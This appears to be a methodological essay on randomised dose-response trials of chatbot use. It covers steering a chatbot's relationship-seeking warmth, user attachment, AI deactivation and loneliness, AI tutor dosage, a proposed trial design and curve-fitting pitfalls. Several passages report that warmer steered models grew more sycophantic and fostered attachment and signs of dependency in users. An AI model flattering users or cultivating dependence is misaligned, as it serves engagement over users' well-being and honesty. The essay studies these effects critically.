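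A second study gave 1,506 people from the same pool a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, with the same random assignment to strength, topic and memory. After four weeks without further sessions, 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey. Comparisons between strengths are randomised within each study, but comparisons across the two studies are not, because people weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month of them. People willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who agree to a single conversation.

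### Outcomes that peaked at moderate strength

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Average difference | Shape across the five strengths |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.4 | Highest at moderate strength |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 | Highest at +0.5 |
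| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Highest at moderate strength |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Highest at moderate strength |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Highest at +0.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Highest at +0.5 |
| Belief that AI systems really are conscious | +4.9 | Rises in a straight line |

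Helpfulness barely differed (+0.2), so people found the warmer versions more pleasant but no more useful.

For most of these outcomes, people responded more strongly to +0.5 than to +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this decline to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. A chatbot that claims to have lived through things may put people off in a similar way. Flattery is another possible explanation, since sycophancy rose with strength. According to the fitted line, however, the effect on belief in AI consciousness kept growing, so the most intense version changed this belief more than the moderate one did, even though it was less appealing. A developer who picked a strength by its appeal alone would miss this effect.

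The location of the peak is uncertain because the study tested only five strengths. When +0.5 comes out highest, a single peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1, which is half the tested range. Most of the fitted curves were cubic polynomials, which have four coefficients, so five strengths leave little information for checking whether a cubic is the right shape (see also tests for a reversal). In their preregistration, the researchers planned to compare only positive with negative strengths, and they turned to curves after seeing how non-linear the results were. However, they had predicted a non-linear pattern in preferences for the calibration study, and they report that their main findings also hold when each strength is treated as a separate category.

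Each participant in the trial experienced only one strength, so the curve describes an average across participants. People probably differ in how much warmth they want. The researchers used answers given before the conversations to classify 56% of participants as "enthusiasts" for relationship-seeking AI and 44% as "sceptics". If sceptics liked a cool chatbot best and enthusiasts a very warm one, the average could peak in the middle even if few individuals preferred a moderate version. In the calibration study, each person rated several strengths, which is a better way to find individual peaks, but only over a few short conversations.

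### How an average hid the goodbye curve

At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would be shut down. They could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, so Kirk and colleagues used it as a measure of attachment that did not rely on self-reports. Overall, 44% said goodbye.

The planned comparison found no significant difference in goodbyes between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions (p = 0.387). But goodbyes did vary across the five strengths, with significant linear and cubic terms (both p < 0.003). They were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking version and also common with the most relationship-avoiding one.

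Both results would be true if, for example, the percentage of people who say goodbye were 44 + 15λ − 20λ³, an invented curve with the same general shape.

| Strength (λ) | Say goodbye |
|---|---|
| −1 | 49% |
| −0.5 | 39% |
| 0 | 44% |
| +0.5 | 49% |
| +1 | 39% |

The rate averages 44% across the two negative strengths and 44% across the two positive ones, so the difference is zero, even though changing the strength from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the rate by ten percentage points. A larger sample would only estimate that zero more precisely. The linear term (+15) describes the rise through the middle of the range, and the cubic term (−20) describes the reversal at both ends.

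A goodbye may not mean the same thing at every strength. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version (−1), 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths. Some of them may have been curious to see whether it would show any feeling, and if so, the high rate of goodbyes at −1 is not a sign of attachment. Saying goodbye does seem to reflect attachment for many participants, because people who did so had reported much more sadness at the end of conversations than people who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 points).

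After a single session, the feature's strength had no detectable effect on whether people said goodbye. About 28% did so then, compared with about 44% after a month (Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.02). The single-session and one-month figures come from different studies, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap.

### Fading appeal and growing attachment

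As the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4, their benefit to mood shrank by 0.12 points a session. On average over the month, participants felt 2.5 points more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one.

Attachment showed the opposite trend. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew over the month, and it grew 0.6 points a week faster for each additional unit of λ. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure that something gives, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting can persist or grow while liking declines.

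There are milder explanations for the same data. The researchers point out that the novelty of a friend or partner also wears off while attachment deepens, although in their trial the feeling of being understood declined too. The rise in sadness may also partly reflect a change in what the question meant. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were "finished this week". The fourth week accounts for the rise, and by then the conversations were finished for good. The steeper rise at higher strengths is harder to explain this way, because everyone answered the same question.

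Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting to see whether the two diverged. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose and wanting fell. The other 23% came to like the chatbot less while wanting it more, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. This last pattern was more common with relationship-seeking versions, with about one additional case for every 23 people exposed. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking version and emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with those who had neither.

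These figures come from exploratory analyses with one-sided tests. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by half a point and whose sadness rose by half a point over the month counts as much as someone with a serious attachment. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

Companion chatbots are not necessarily more habit-forming than other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that in Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion chatbot. Kirk and colleagues had no comparable activity in their trial. Their randomised comparisons show that a warmer chatbot produces more attachment than a colder one, but not how either compares with other pastimes.

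### Effects on well-being

None of the turning points concerns well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined four questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general well-being) and one for social health (mainly loneliness and social connections). After a month, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

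These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average differences. But like the comparison that came out null for goodbyes, this one groups +0.5 with +1 and −0.5 with −1. If moderate warmth helped people's emotional health and intense warmth harmed it by the same amount, the comparison could still give zero. Anyone who cites this trial as evidence that warmth does not affect well-being should look at the means for each of the five strengths, which can be calculated from the researchers' published replication data.

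People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Topics were assigned at random, but the groups also differed in the ratings they gave and the material they received. The emotional group rated their mood and their satisfaction with the chosen part of their life before and after every conversation, while the policy group rated their views on an issue. At the end of each week, one group received links to health information and the other received news coverage. Rating one's satisfaction with a difficult relationship every day might lower well-being whatever the chatbot replies.

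The difference between the two topics could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that policy conversations did good, so Kirk and colleagues compared the four-week participants with people who had had only one session. Emotional conversations made no detectable difference to emotional health (+0.01 SD, interval −0.04 to 0.07), while policy conversations seemed to improve it. They conclude that emotional conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

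The figure for the policy conversations needs checking. The paper gives an improvement of 0.09 SD with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.25. An interval from this kind of regression should be centred on the estimate, but this one is centred on 0.165. Either the estimate or the interval could be the misprint, but 0.09 fits the other results better. The single session showed no effect of topic, so the difference in benefit between the two topics over the month should be close to the 0.06 SD found within the four-week trial. The difference is 0.08 SD if the estimate is 0.09, and about 0.155 SD if it is 0.165. If 0.09 is right and the interval is as wide as the one for emotional conversations, it should run from about 0.03 to 0.15. Even a corrected figure would come from a non-randomised comparison.

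The trials cannot locate a break-even point because every participant talked to the chatbot at least once, and λ = 0 is the model's default behaviour, not an absence of warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot for 12 sessions over three weeks, or to no chatbot. That trial could not have found a turning point because it compared three kinds of chatbot instead of graded strengths, but researchers could add a no-chatbot group to a trial with graded strengths.

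Such a group is also harder to compare with the others, because people with little to do are less likely to drop out. In the sycophancy trial, 15.7% of people with a chatbot failed to complete all the sessions, while 10% of the control group failed to complete the two surveys. The paper reports no significant difference in drop-out across conditions, but its test result (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) matches a comparison of three groups, so the test probably covered only the three chatbot groups. Giving the control group a simple task, such as the word games that Guingrich and Graziano used, would make the groups easier to compare.

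### Prompts and separately trained models as alternatives

The easiest way to vary a chatbot's warmth is to write instructions such as "be slightly warm" or "be extremely warm". Kirk and colleagues compared this method with steering a Llama model. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet written instructions for the same number of levels, and an automated grader scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Each unit of strength added 2.39 points for the steered Llama model, 1.83 for Claude and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

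This comparison is weaker evidence for steering than it appears. It compares one steered model with two different prompted ones, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap. A steeper slope also means that the steps were larger, not that they were more even, and more extreme instructions might have produced larger steps too. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), which compared the two methods for controlling the style and content of summaries, found that steering gave stronger control in small models but that prompts worked equally well in larger ones, with hardly any loss of text quality.

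Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when users ask the chatbot to change its manner. Kirk and colleagues simulated conversations in which the user does this halfway through, for example by asking it to "act more like a tool". With prompted models, such requests lowered relationship-seeking by 3.9 to 4.5 points out of ten, which practically erased the assigned dose. With steering at −1.5 or +1.5, the average shift was less than 0.25 points. In a trial with prompted versions, participants who dislike their assigned version could get the chatbot to change it, so they would again partly choose their own dose.

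That test used strengths outside the range of the trials, so it doesn't show that a model at +0.5, where most of the curves peak, would resist change as well. The unsteered model did not, as it shifted by 4.2 points on request. People assigned to λ = 0 could therefore have made their chatbot much warmer or colder, so the researchers based their main comparisons on the positive and negative strengths. For the same reason, the middle of the curve is the least well-controlled part.

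A third option is to train a separate model for each strength, but the main risk is that training also changes other features. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth were less reliable and more sycophantic, even though its instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style required the rewriter to keep every fact and add little length. An experiment comparing such a model with the original would therefore vary accuracy along with warmth. Each additional dose also requires another training run, whereas a steering vector needs only a different multiplier.

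Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that trained steering vectors usually need a carefully chosen strength, and that applying them to the whole text can reduce quality regardless of strength. They propose steering only a few tokens of the prompt and learning the strength during training. A learned strength suits a finished product better than a dose-finding trial, where researchers have to vary the strength.

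Vectors may also work poorly outside the setting in which researchers derived them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that the traits became significantly weaker when the model summarised texts or wrote emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits and made the output less coherent. This makes it harder to run the most obvious follow-up to the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which would use two vectors to vary warmth and sycophancy independently. It might work better to control warmth by steering and sycophancy by an instruction about when to disagree, provided that a calibration study confirmed that each could change without the other.

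### What a developer could copy

Kirk and colleagues had to use an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but a developer has access to its own model's weights and could steer the model its customers use. The calibration study is the cheapest part to copy and arguably the most useful. With a few hundred people, a developer could learn whether users notice the intended differences and at what strength the text begins to deteriorate. Participants should have the kinds of conversation the product is for, because the same multiplier may have a weaker effect on other tasks.

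The developer could then place its current product on the same scale. Kirk and colleagues used an automated grader to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.27. If the peak is near +0.5, making such a model slightly warmer would increase both its appeal and users' attachment to it. Appeal and attachment peaked at about the same strength, so no setting in the trial maximised appeal while keeping attachment low. First impressions do seem to exaggerate the appeal of warmth, since more than half of the advantage in engagement had gone after 20 sessions. A developer that chooses between versions by users' ratings of single conversations will therefore tend to pick a warmer one than users would prefer after a month.

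In the trial, the developer should place most strengths near the point where it expects the curve to change direction. Testing +0.25, +0.5 and +0.75 would locate a peak near +0.5 better than testing −1 and −0.5. Its analysis should also let the curve's shape change over time. The model that Kirk and colleagues fitted allows the curve to tilt from session to session but not to bend differently, so it would poorly describe a month in which the preferred strength moved from +0.5 to +0.25. Randomly assigning the amount of use as well would show whether warmth that is harmless at ten minutes a day is still harmless at an hour.

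Many products now let users choose between a warm and a formal personality. Comparing the people who pick each one would reintroduce the problems of self-chosen use. If the developer randomises the default personality and leaves users free to switch, comparing people by their assigned default gives a fair estimate of the default's effect, including on those who switch away.

A trial that may increase attachment also needs safeguards. Kirk and colleagues included a button in every conversation that let participants end the chat and report harm, sent them resources every week, and explained the study's purpose at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. That is reassuring for a general sample of adults who use a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes a day, but a developer that recruits its heaviest or loneliest users should expect more risk and set rules in advance for stopping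 the trial.

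## Assigning how much and how long people use a chatbot

To learn how much chatbot use is too much, researchers have to randomise use itself, not just a feature such as warmth. They can require a minimum amount of use, cap it, remove access, stagger start dates, or give some people one session and others many. Each design shifts a different group of people along the dose-response curve, so two sound trials of the same product can produce results that seem to conflict.

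Take again the invented curve effect = 0.04d − 0.002d² SD, which peaks at 10 minutes a day and returns to zero at 20. Suppose that, if left alone, equal numbers of people would use the chatbot for 5, 15 and 25 minutes a day. The table shows how their well-being would change under three designs.

| Usual minutes a day | Required minimum of 10 | Cap of 10 | Access removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.15 |
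| 15 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 25 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| Average | +0.02 | +0.17 | −0.02 |

Setting a minimum raises use only among light users, so it describes the low-dose end of the curve. A cap lowers use only among people above it, which tests whether they were past the turning point. Removing access compares each person's usual dose with zero, as is needed to find a break-even point.

Requiring a minimum amount of chatbot use can show the effect of more use only if researchers assign different minimums. Fang and colleagues required everyone in their ChatGPT trial to use it for at least five minutes a day, so the requirement could not show what an extra minute does. Limits often change how people use the chatbot as well as how much. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students a textbook alone, the textbook with unrestricted access to an AI tutor, or the textbook with a tutor they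 could use only after reading on their own first. Access to a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD, and scores were 0.21 SD higher with unrestricted access than with restricted access. The restricted group also had to work in a different order, so that difference may not be due to the amount of access alone.

Researchers can vary length of use by staggering when people start. If one randomly chosen group gets a chatbot in January and another in February, a survey at the end of March compares three months of use with two, in the same season and on the same version of the product. Once the last group has started, however, there is no longer a group without the chatbot to compare against. For people who already use chatbots, researchers can instead stagger when they stop.

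When researchers compare one session with many, as Kirk and colleagues did, the total time also differs. Their month of daily conversations added up to 100 to 200 minutes, while the single session took 30 to 40. To separate the effect of the number of days from that of the number of minutes, researchers would have to give some people the same total time in fewer, longer sessions.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

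*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct test of dose-dependence. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. The one-day group was the control, and its short break was meant to reduce drop-out and to make participants less likely to report whatever they thought the researchers expected.

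A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and checked each person's recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on other devices. Most participants (84%) said they used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.028). The 14-day group also saw others in person more often (+0.18 SD) and reported more social support (+0.10 SD). The difference between the groups in time spent socialising grew by about 0.02 SD a day. There was no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or working hours. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking AI as they normally would.

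Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group (p = 0.016). Everyone was free to use AI again by then, but the 14-day group reported using it less, so the difference in loneliness may come partly from continued lower use and not only from a lasting effect of the break. However, the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use.

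On average, then, these users were lonelier with AI than during two weeks without it. A two-week break is not quite the same as never having used AI. If someone has lost a few friends through a year of use, two weeks without AI will not bring them back. On the other hand, being paid to take a break may prompt people to seek company only for a while.

### Daily time and length of use in the deactivation trial

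Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of stopping depended on how people had used AI before. Before assignment, they recorded how long each person used AI per day and the age of their account, and balanced the two groups on intensity of use and account age. The randomised comparison is therefore valid for light users and heavy users separately. If light use reduced loneliness and heavy use increased it, stopping should make light users lonelier and heavy users less lonely.

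Daily time did not alter the effect of stopping on loneliness (interaction 0.002, p = 0.965), but account age did (−0.109, p = 0.021), with longer-standing users gaining more from stopping. If both coefficients are per SD of the user characteristic, stopping would make someone with an account of average age 0.10 SD less lonely and someone one SD above average 0.21 SD less lonely, while someone one SD below average would hardly change. On the fitted line, people two SDs below average would become 0.12 SD lonelier, which would put the break-even point somewhere in the first months of use. But this reversal depends on assuming a linear relationship, and the trial excluded people with less than a month of use.

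Nobody assigned account age either. People who signed up early may have had different jobs or social lives from those who joined later, and someone who opened an account in 2023 may have used it little until 2026. The result fits the idea that harm builds up with length of use, and it is better evidence than a survey would be because the study randomised who stopped.

The null result for daily time (p = 0.965) does not rule out a sizable interaction. The published figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the data are compatible with an interaction of about 0.09 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the average effect. At one end of that range, stopping would help people one SD above average in daily time almost twice as much as average users, and at the other it would barely help them. The two interactions also differ by only about 1.7 standard errors (p of about 0.09,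 if their errors are independent), so the trial does not firmly establish that length of use matters more than amount.

Several features of the design would have hidden a curve even in a larger sample. Zhao and colleagues excluded people who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, the group in which a benefit of light use would be most likely to appear. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates would tend to flatten any relation between use and its effect. Participants also had to accept $40 a week to stop, which excluded anyone who valued the chatbot more than that, perhaps including the most dependent users. Nobody was assigned an amount between zero and their usual use, so the trial cannot show whether cutting down to ten minutes would have worked better than stopping.

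Drop-out adds some doubt about the main result. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the control group had left. Money is a likely reason, since people earned $80 for compliance in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the control group. By a rough calculation, about one in seven of the people who finished in the 14-day group would have left if they had been in the control group. They could account for the whole 0.10 SD effect only if their loneliness fell by about 0.7 SD more than that of the others who finished. Differential drop-out therefore probably did not create the whole effect, but it could have created part of it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted participants to correct for drop-out. By the follow-up, 24% of the 14-day group and 34% of the control group were missing.

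### How much students used AI tutors

In education, researchers usually assign access or a target number of hours, but teachers and students decide how far to comply, and they may hardly comply at all. LA School Report describes a tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Uptake was much higher in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms, half of which used the Gemini chatbot's tutoring mode. The researchers asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks. Classrooms averaged about 15 hours, and 69% of students reached the target. Scores rose by 0.258 SD.

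The report's section on dosage also states that students gained 0.016 SD more for each extra hour they used the tutor. The researchers calculated this figure by using random assignment as an instrument for hours, which in effect divides the difference between the two groups by the average number of hours. They did not compare students who used the tutor for different lengths of time, so the estimate could have been about the same even if heavy use had cancelled the benefit. Suppose that three-quarters of students had used the tutor for 12 hours and gained 0.344 SD, and the rest had used it for 24 hours and gained nothing. Average use would be 15 hours, the average gain 0.258 SD, and the estimate 0.017 SD an hour.

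Google DeepMind's (2026) announcement of the results is even easier to misread. It reports that students in classrooms that aimed for 12 hours "saw even higher gains", equal to 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress instead of 1.2 to 1.7. The higher range is the lower one multiplied by 0.380/0.258, where 0.380 SD is the estimated effect of reaching 12 hours. That estimate rescales the same difference between classrooms with and without the tutor, and it assumes students who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing from the hours they did complete.

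In the Sierra Leone data, the estimated effect changed sign between grades, from −0.08 SD in grade 7 to +0.35 SD in grade 8. Only 16 classrooms were in grade 7, so the negative estimate needs replication. If the two grades also used the tutor for different numbers of hours, a graph of gains against hours could show a reversal that the hours did not cause.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned grade levels in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during remedial mathematics sessions. Schools scheduled 25 to 40 minutes a day, but on average students practised for about 30 minutes a week and opened 1.7 conversations with the tutor. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

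Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low convert this into an effect per hour of practice (0.007 SD) and an effect on students who stayed in the programme, and call the results "three expressions of one experimental contrast". Dividing by conversations instead gives 0.040 SD for each weekly chat, and they find it hard to believe that talking to the tutor had that effect. Practice and conversation rose together, so the experiment cannot show which one raised scores. The gains were similar to those from the same platform without AI, which suggests that practice did.

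The Tennessee trial offers some evidence on length of use. The researchers assigned whole grades to the program, so as students moved up, some had it for two years, some for one and some for neither. In the second year, newly assigned students gained 0.22 SD compared with students never assigned, while students in their second year of assignment gained 0.09 SD. This suggests diminishing returns rather than a reversal. The evidence is weak because whether students stay in remedial classes for two years depends on their progress, and Oreopoulos and Low treat the analysis as exploratory.

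Trials at universities have produced effects of opposite sign. In a trial with 30 instructors at one US university, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD on exams that students took without AI (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Both figures compare having a tool with not having it. They come from different tools and courses, so they are not two points on one dose-response curve.

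To test the effect of amount, researchers could assign classrooms to, say, 6, 12 or 24 hours with the same tutor. They can also vary whether use is required. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomised both access to a tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. The tutor helped students with the next question, but its effects on a test a week later were small and imprecisely estimated.

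### Better practice and worse exams

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, reported a result that people often describe as a reversal. As Oreopoulos and Low summarise it, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

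The effect changes sign between performance with help and performance without it, as in the experiments where participants lost their AI assistant partway through. A dose reversal would require the same measure to rise at one dose and fall at another, as in the last column of this invented example.

| Hours of AI help a week | Practice score with AI | Later exam, no reversal | Later exam, reversal |
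|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 48 | 53 |
| 4 | 75 | 42 | 42 |

If the first two columns of scores were true, no amount of AI help would improve exam scores, and advice to use it in moderation would only limit the harm. If the last column were true, an hour a week would be the best of the three amounts. In both cases, a trial comparing four hours with none would show practice scores rising by 25 points and exam scores falling by 8.

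Testing students later does not measure the effect of length of use either. A student who has AI for one week and takes an exam two months later has still had only one week of exposure. To vary length of use, researchers would give some students AI for one week and others for eight, then test everyone without it after the same delay. The two GPT-4 versions differ in what the chatbot does, so that comparison belongs with feature strength more than with amount.

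### Ten minutes a day for five weeks, and a year later

The longest follow-up of assigned emotional use began in the summer of 2024. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to talk to one of four chatbots for at least 10 minutes a day about matters such as personal struggles and stress. Another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. The researchers sent reminders and checked about 10% of participants for compliance each week.

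After five weeks, attachment to the chatbot had risen by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second (p = 0.035 for the difference). Percentages exaggerate small changes on a five-point scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100% and a rise from 4 to 5 as 25%. Average attachment stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Dependence rose by about 9% in both groups, and the interval for the difference ran from roughly −12 to +10 percentage points. The assigned group agreed slightly more that AI had made their mental health problems worse (1.57 against 1.22 out of 5), but on average both groups disagreed.

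This design tests whether telling people to use AI for emotional support has any effect. It cannot locate a turning point, because everyone in the assigned group was given the same minimum amount of use and the comparison group's use was not zero. About a quarter of participants also dropped out.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 participants a year later. No difference between the original groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the paper suggests that assigning this kind of use may not increase the risk of problematic use. The estimates are too imprecise to be very reassuring. The assigned group scored 0.23 SD higher on problematic use, with an interval of about −0.15 to +0.61 calculated from the group sizes. People who did not return had also been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health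 condition than those who did.

The assigned group was lonelier at the follow-up, scoring 6.4 versus 5.6 on a scale from 3 to 9 (p = 0.024 before correction, 0.20 after). Part of this gap may have existed from the start, when the full groups scored 6.6 and 6.3. Even if ten minutes a day for five weeks had an effect at the time, it would be unlikely to show up clearly a year later in a sample this small.

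Suh and colleagues then pooled the groups and looked at use that people chose themselves. More frequent users reported more problematic use, but using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for more of the link between people's earlier motives and their later problems than frequency did. These measures came from a single survey, so they don't establish cause, but they give researchers who assign usage time a reason to record what people do in that time. Someone told to talk to a chatbot for an hour may run out of practical questions and turn to personal ones, so the longer assignment would also change the kind of use.

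### A layout with four amounts and two versions

Researchers could look for a turning point, a break-even point and a crossover in one trial by assigning people to use either no chatbot or a plain or warm version for 10, 30 or 60 minutes a day. This would make seven groups, one without a chatbot and one for each of the six combinations of version and daily time.

| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
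|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Warm version | Group 5 | Group 6 | Group 7 |

Group 1 has no chatbot and is the comparison group for both rows. If people with 10 minutes do better than Group 1 and people with 60 minutes do worse, the break-even point lies between those amounts, and the 30-minute group narrows the range. Comparing the three amounts within a row gives a range for the turning point. Comparing the two rows at each amount shows whether the version that is better at 10 minutes is worse at 60.

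Eight weeks would leave time for a habit to form. Half of Group 1 could lose access at the start and the other half after four weeks, which would show whether the effect of stopping grows over time. The widening gap in socialising in the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that it does. The study app should close when participants reach their assigned limit and send reminders to those who are below it. It should count only active minutes, because people who find an hour tedious will leave the chat open and do something else.

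#### Whether to assign an hour a day

It is hard to justify paying someone who talks to a chatbot for five minutes a day to talk to it for an hour when the harm under study is a dependence that might outlast the trial. The argument for doing so is that companies expose large numbers of people to products designed for long use without monitoring any of them, and a trial with volunteers, weekly checks and an end date would be safer. But the volunteers would take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, mostly for the benefit of others.

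Recruiting people whose phones already record about an hour of chatbot use a day avoids most of the problem. The 60-minute groups then continue roughly as before, and everyone else cuts down. But the curve applies to established heavy users, some of whom may already be past the phase when use was most harmful or most helpful. A separate trial could assign lighter users to 0, 10 or 30 minutes. Even 30 minutes may be a large increase for them, so researchers should begin with 10 and add the 30-minute group only if the first participants come to no harm.

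Reducing use carries risks too. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant who cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT. Someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support should not lose it suddenly without another source of help, and researchers may have to exclude people if they cannot provide one.

#### People who do not keep to their minutes

The main analysis should compare people by the amount of use the researchers assigned. If everyone who feels worse on 60 minutes cuts down to 30, counting them in the 30-minute group would make an hour look safer than it is and half an hour look more harmful. The researchers should report actual minutes alongside the results, and decide in advance how far apart the groups' actual use must be for the trial to count as a test. If people assigned to 30 and 60 minutes average 28 and 35, similar outcomes are weak evidence about the effects of an hour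 a day.

When a trial assigns several amounts of use, researchers can also estimate how the dose-response curve bends by using the assignments as instruments for both minutes and minutes squared. A two-group trial, such as the one in Sierra Leone, does not allow this. The analysis still assumes that people in the different groups, including those who do not follow their assignment, would respond in the same way on average to a given change in minutes, so it should supplement the comparison by assigned amount, not replace it.

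#### Other chatbots

People who lose access to one chatbot can open another within seconds. On the invented curve, 10 minutes of use a day produces a gain of 0.20 SD over no use. If people in Group 1 secretly used another chatbot for 12 minutes a day, they would gain 0.19 SD, and 10 minutes would appear to have almost no effect. Such substitution can hide a benefit or move the apparent break-even point.

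Zhao and colleagues blocked websites in one browser, so participants could still use rival apps on their phones. The researchers also checked ChatGPT histories, which covered other devices, but they had to rely on participants to report any other assistants they used on those devices. The new trial should record time in all AI apps, with consent, and ask participants each week about use on other people's devices and at work. Banning AI at work would exclude many people and introduce a second change, so the researchers could allow a list of work tools, limit them to work tasks in every group, and count any personal conversation towards the daily amount.

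#### People who leave

Participants should be able to stop using the chatbot without leaving the study. Someone who gives up on a 60-minute assignment after a week should still receive every questionnaire, because the outcomes of people who could not tolerate an hour are part of the effect of assigning it. Payment should depend on completing surveys and be equal in all groups. This would avoid the gap between $80 and $5.71 in the deactivation trial, and nobody would lose money by using the chatbot less.

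Some participants will drop out of any such study. Before seeing the results, the researchers should choose how to test whether dropout could have changed the conclusion, for instance by calculating how much worse or better off the dropouts would have to be than the people who stayed to change it. A finding that 60 minutes is harmless deserves little confidence if a third of the people assigned to 60 minutes dropped out, compared with a tenth of those in the other groups.

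#### Stopping for harm

The trial needs a safety rule for individual participants that does not depend on the group results. A short weekly questionnaire could cover low mood, sleep, loss of control over use and thoughts of suicide. If someone crosses a preset threshold, a clinician would contact them the same day, and they could use the chatbot as much or as little as they chose. They would stay in the analysis under their original assignment, because excluding them would remove evidence of the harm the trial set out to measure.

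A board independent of the researchers and the company should also compare the groups partway through. If an hour a day is clearly worse than 10 minutes on a serious outcome, the board can end the 60-minute groups and let the rest continue. The threshold should be strict, because an early difference may be chance and trials that stop at a striking result tend to exaggerate it. The board should stop a group only for harm, not for a benefit at two weeks, because a later reversal would start with an early benefit.

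## Testing for a reversal and choosing the sample size

A trial that assigns several amounts of chatbot use produces an average outcome at each amount, while a survey or usage logs produce a scatter of points. In both cases, researchers have to test whether the outcome really changes direction or only appears to because of noise or the type of curve they fitted. These tests don't remove confounding when participants choose how much they use the chatbot.

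### Why a significant squared term is not evidence of a reversal

Researchers usually regress the outcome on minutes of use and minutes squared. They report an inverted U if the squared term is significant and the fitted peak lies within the observed range. This method can falsely indicate a reversal when the true curve only levels off. For example, a trial might assign equal groups to five amounts of use, with a benefit that stops growing at 20 minutes a day but never declines. The fitted curve could still peak within the tested range and then fall.

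| Minutes a day | True effect (SD) | Best-fitting parabola (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

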